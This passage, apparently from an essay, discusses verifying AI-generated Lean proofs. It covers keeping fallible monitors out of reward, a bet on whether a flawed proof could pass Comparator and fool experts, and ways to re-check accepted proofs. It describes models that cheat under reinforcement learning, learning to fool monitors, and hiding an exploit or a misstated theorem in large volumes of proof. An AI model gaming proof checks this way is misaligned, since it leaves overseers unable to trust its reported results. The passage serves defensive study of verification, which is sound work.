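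For proof checking, the benchmark supports giving a rejected proof zero reward and keeping it in the update. It also suggests keeping a fallible monitor's judgment out of the reward, since the policy may learn to fool the monitor. GasStationManager tried using language models to review Lean proofs. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both noticed the `apply?` in DeepSeek's invalid miniF2F proof, but they also rejected another proof that had passed the checkers, because they couldn't follow its tactics. Such models are more useful for choosing which accepted proofs a person should look at.

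### A bet on whether people would notice

If the automated checks fail, people may still notice a false proof. Max and Thomas have a bet on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and fool experts for 48 hours. The proof must claim an important result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined and discussed it. The flaw can be an exploit of Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement.

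Max argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Experience in computer security has also made him doubt claims that a system is safe. Some attacks exploit the physics of memory chips, which software designers had taken for granted, and even short programs can be very hard to interpret.

Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he thinks an exploit that gets past the kernel will usually look wrong in some other way. The faulty declaration in the false Collatz disproof, for example, fails as ordinary source code. Experts can also load the exported proof into a fresh process and study it without running the attacker's code. He worries most about volume, since a model could hide a small exploit in millions of lines.

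Thomas has the better argument about kernel exploits, at least for proofs short enough to inspect. But the terms also allow Max to win with a misstated theorem, and Comparator can't detect the mistake if it is in the challenge file. Thomas acknowledges he has given this possibility less attention.

Experts can't inspect every rollout in a training run, but some of Thomas's inspections could be automated. A script could turn the declarations in each accepted proof back into source code, have Lean process them again, and flag any that fail. Lean can't always process its own printed output, so some valid proofs would fail too. Flagged proofs should therefore go to a person for review, with their rewards unchanged.
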